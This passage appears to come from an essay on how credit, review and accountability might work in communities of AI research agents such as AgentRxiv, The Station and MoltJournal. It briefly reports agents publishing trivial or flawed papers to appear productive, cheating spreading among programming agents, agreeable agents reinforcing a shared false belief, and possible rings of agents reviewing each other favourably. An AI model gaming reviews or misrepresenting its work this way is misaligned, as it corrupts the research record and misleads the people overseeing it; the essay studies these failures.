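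Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that poor communication helps mainly when learning is difficult, with few researchers, small samples and methods that are nearly equally good. For easier problems, it's better to share everything. Much of the research people would want to hand to agents is probably difficult.

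Co-Scientist resembles Zollman's fully connected community because it adds one summary of criticism to the other agents' prompts. That summary is weaker evidence than the trial results in Zollman's model, since it contains only one language model's opinions. A designer could instead run several separate groups of agents, each with its own feedback, and let them compare hypotheses only after a fixed amount of work.

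### Papers that agents write for each other

Agents have ratings, computing time and citations in place of the credit that human researchers get, though none of these is quite equivalent to it. In Co-Scientist, a rating belongs to a hypothesis, and an agent gains nothing when its hypothesis wins. Computing time can go to a particular agent, as in Research City. Citations need an archive of papers that agents can read.

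*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced one of the first such archives, a preprint server for groups of agents called laboratories. In each laboratory, agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and professor read the literature, run experiments and write a paper. Other laboratories can read the paper as soon as it is on the server. The server's search converts papers and queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the papers closest to the query.

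The human researchers set one goal, to improve a small model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by changing how it was prompted. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, reading five of its own earlier papers and five human ones each time. Its best method raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their papers achieved a relative improvement of 13.7%, compared with 11.4% for one. They also achieved their gains sooner, but used more computing power.

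Part of the eight-point rise may be luck, because the top scorer among 40 equally good methods could lead by up to about four points on 500 problems. The best method also helped on other tests and with other models, by 3.3% on average, so at least some of the improvement was real.

AgentRxiv shows that agents can build on each other's papers without receiving credit. But the agents' goal came with a score, so a laboratory could tell which earlier methods worked without trusting their authors. The search ranks papers by similarity to the query, so a wrong paper can rank as high as a right one. In a field where checking a claim takes months, agents would need some other reason to prefer one paper over another.

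### The Station

The Station, a simulated world from the research group DualverseAI, is closer to a scientific community (Chung and Du, 2025). It has an archive, a mail room and a public forum, and a handful of agents choose their own experiments. Each agent takes one turn per "tick" and lasts for a limited number of ticks, after which a new agent can inherit its family name and private notes.

To publish in the archive, an agent has to satisfy a reviewer agent outside the simulated world. The reviewer requires extensive experiments, no sweeping generalisations and little overlap with papers already in the archive. It reads all the submissions in one long conversation, so it can compare a new paper with earlier ones. The reviewer accepted some papers only after rejecting them repeatedly, and some agents failed because of trivial formatting errors.

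The designers also tried to keep agents from agreeing too early. Agents younger than 50 ticks could not see other agents' submissions, though they could read their own family's notes. If the best score hadn't improved for a while, typically 100 ticks, all agents received a message instructing them to abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler. Going by Zollman's model, both rules should help on hard problems.

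The 2025 Station beat the best previous results on tasks in mathematics, biology and machine learning. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.5877 against 0.5867 for combining genetic data from different laboratories. Others were larger, such as 94.9% of levels solved in the puzzle game Sokoban, against 91.1% for the best earlier method of the same type. In the genetic data task, one agent's idea was still in use more than 1,000 ticks later, in code that other agents had extended, long after that agent had reached the end of its life. Human scientists would have cited the agent for years.

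All these tasks had a score, but *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested agents without one. The study took the research questions of three recent conference papers, hid the findings, turned off web access and counted how many findings the agents rediscovered. The Station recovered 62.7% on average, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent system from OpenAI and between 14.4% and 20.6% for versions of The AI Scientist. A language model did the counting, but a blinded author of one of the papers agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgements.

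Some of these findings, particularly those from 2025, may have been in the models' training data. That alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the other systems used some of the same models and had the same experiment time.

For this version, Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from drifting towards easy questions. A Supervisor agent makes the others choose research directions and keep to them for at least 60 ticks, but may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 ticks, each agent must also assess its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. Removing both mechanisms reduced the share of findings recovered on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. The other systems recovered 6% to 19% on that task, so most of the Station's advantage must come from something else. It could come from the archive, the reviewer, the mixture of models or the freedom to choose a direction,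 but the experiments don't separate their effects.

In the Station, the Supervisor must run on a GPT model and have published at least one paper, so the first GPT agent to publish gets the job. It then lives much longer but may no longer run experiments or publish. Citations are also a weak reward. The Supervisor expects every research proposal to cite at least five papers from the archive, so a citation count would partly measure how well agents follow this rule.

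### A society without a task

Chung and Du also ran a version called the Open Station, which had no research goal and no reviewer. Five agents from four companies ran in it for 700 ticks. They noticed that the same action used different numbers of tokens at different times. This happened because messages from other agents made their prompts longer, but the agents concluded that the Station was alive and that the changes were its "metabolism".

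The agents then agreed that only one of them should be active at a time, out of respect for the Station. This reduced the number of messages and therefore tokens, which the agents took as confirmation. Chung and Du report no conflicts between the agents at any stage, and attribute the delusion to agreeable models and a lack of outside evidence.

A human scientist in that world would have had a strong reason to test the theory, since refuting a widely held belief is a good way to become famous. In the Open Station, nobody stood to gain from disagreeing. Mixing model families, which may help against shared errors, didn't produce a dissenter here. Giving agents credit for disagreeing might not have worked either, because the agents awarding it would have been the same ones who believed in the metabolism.

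### Paying for papers with reviews

On MoltJournal, a preprint server that Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, agents need credits to publish and can earn them only by writing reviews judged adequate. Torres reports that agents submit, review and revise papers under five rules, which software enforces without an editor-in-chief. Review panels draw on different model families where possible, and every submission, review and decision goes into a log that anyone can download.

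This addresses Törnberg's complaint that academia rewards writing more than reviewing. If a paper needed three reviews and submitting it took three credits, for example, agents that wanted to publish more would have to review more, and the number of reviews would keep up with the number of papers.

The scheme rewards reviews that are judged adequate at the time, whether or not they turn out to be right. An agent trying to earn credits with little effort would write reviews just good enough to pass. The scheme could hold back some of the credits until someone has re-run a random sample of the papers, then give more to reviewers who had spotted the ones that failed. One owner could also run twenty agents that review each other favorably. The public log should make such rings easier to find, as long as it's possible to tell which agents have the same owner. MoltJournal is too new for anyone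 to know how serious these problems are.

The November 2026 experiment involved 936 agents and 35 laboratories, and produced studies that were rigorous but not very novel. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than human researchers do, and still needed human guidance. The lack of novelty may be because the agents gain nothing by being first, or because of the narrow range of ideas that Bao's team found. If the agents don't have novel ideas, rewarding novelty won't help much.

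### The case for doing without credit

Perhaps agents don't need credit. People need a reason to publish, to try an unfashionable approach or to spend a year on a replication, but an agent will do any of these if someone tells it to. A designer can assign four agents to one approach and two to the other, rather than accept the five and one that selfish choices would produce. The designer can also require agents to report negative results, which human authors often leave unpublished.

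Agents that don't work for credit might avoid some of the harm that credit does in human science. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled that harm in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, new laboratories are more likely to copy the methods of laboratories that publish more. Careful work takes time, so careless laboratories publish more, and their methods spread. False findings become more common even though nobody cheats or intends to lower standards. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

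In a hypothetical field, one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory tests 10 hypotheses a year, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. A hasty laboratory tests 40 a year, detects 40% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones.

| Laboratory | True findings per year | False findings per year | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
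| Careful | 0.8 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Hasty | 1.6 | 3.6 | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes about four times as many findings as the careful one, so a university that hires by counting papers will prefer the hasty laboratory's students. If the university could subtract the number of false findings from the number of true ones, it would prefer students from the careful laboratory, but it would need to know which findings are false.

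Agents can avoid this problem only if their designers don't recreate it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the harm doesn't depend on scientists being ambitious, because it comes from copying the laboratories that publish most. A developer who tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most accepted papers is applying the same selection, even if the agents get no credit, and can cause in a week the harm that takes decades in human science.

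Agents may also seek publications that bring them no benefit. Du and Chung say agents in the Station have often shown the behaviours listed in one of its self-assessment prompts, which include "publishing trivial or flawed papers in order to appear productive". The agents probably learned what a productive researcher looks like from human writing, or from instructions that present publishing as an achievement. In Vaid's experiments with programming agents, cheating likewise spread through a shared record of accepted work.

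### Somebody has to choose the goal

Assigning tasks also leaves the hardest decision, what to study, to the designer. In AgentRxiv, people chose a mathematics test and the agents worked on it. This works well when the goal is clear and people agree that it matters, but much of the skill in research is choosing a question worth months of work.

Agents are still poor at choosing what to research. In the Station study, a researcher rated 24 proposals by agents that went beyond the findings of the researcher's own paper, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5. The researcher thought the proposals focused on minor details. Du and Chung compare this with looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

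If a human designer chose the questions instead, every agent would depend on the judgement of one person or company. If the designer wrongly dismissed an approach, no agent would try it. In human science, a stubborn researcher can ignore the consensus, find some money and risk a career on being right, as Marshall and Warren did. The hope of credit encourages such researchers without requiring anyone at the centre to know in advance which of them is right.

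This is probably the best argument for giving agents some form of credit, though it holds only if the agents start with different views. Six copies of one model with the same prompt will tend to favour the same approach. A designer could give them different evidence or starting assumptions, or assign some at random to unpopular ideas. Random assignment is crude, but it takes few resources and agents can't influence it with flattery.

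The Station would be a good place to compare these options. Researchers could run it with the same models and total computing power in three ways: dividing that power equally, giving more to agents whose results others had successfully used, or having a person assign the directions. They could score the runs against Du and Chung's list of hidden findings. Du and Chung ran each task three times, which is enough to notice a large difference, but this comparison would need more runs and tasks.

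### Who answers for a mistake

Assignment and computing time don't settle who is responsible when a paper is wrong. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and objects to calling them scientists for related reasons. People who use agents have to oversee the agents' work carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

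A system can cut the computing time of an agent whose results fail, or stop using it. This may well improve the system's output, because unreliable agents then do less of the work. But it's more like replacing a faulty instrument than holding a colleague accountable, because the agent has no career or reputation to lose and its operator can quickly start a fresh copy.

Accountability also means that someone who finds a problem can write to the author, and the author has to explain what happened. An agent with good records can answer such a letter. In the later version of the Station, however, ordinary agents live for at most 150 ticks, so the agent that made a mistake may be gone by the time another discovers it. Its successor didn't make the decisions and can only reconstruct them from the family's notes.

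Pennock's answer keeps a person in charge, which seems right, but it limits how much research a person can responsibly publish. If checking a paper properly takes a day, someone whose agents write twenty papers a day can take responsibility for only one of them. They would be putting their name on the other nineteen without knowing whether those papers are sound.

The person credited with the agents' work usually still has a career, so the incentives to publish remain even if the agents have none. They may get worse, because a hasty laboratory can now test 4,000 hypotheses a year instead of 40 while its owner gets the credit. Universities and funders could reduce the temptation by judging a few of a researcher's papers in depth instead of counting them all.

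Archives could help by keeping a record for each operator as well as each agent. The record would show how many of the operator's results were randomly selected and re-run, and how many of those held up. Starting a new copy of an agent wouldn't erase the operator's record, and an operator with a good record would risk damaging it by publishing unchecked papers.
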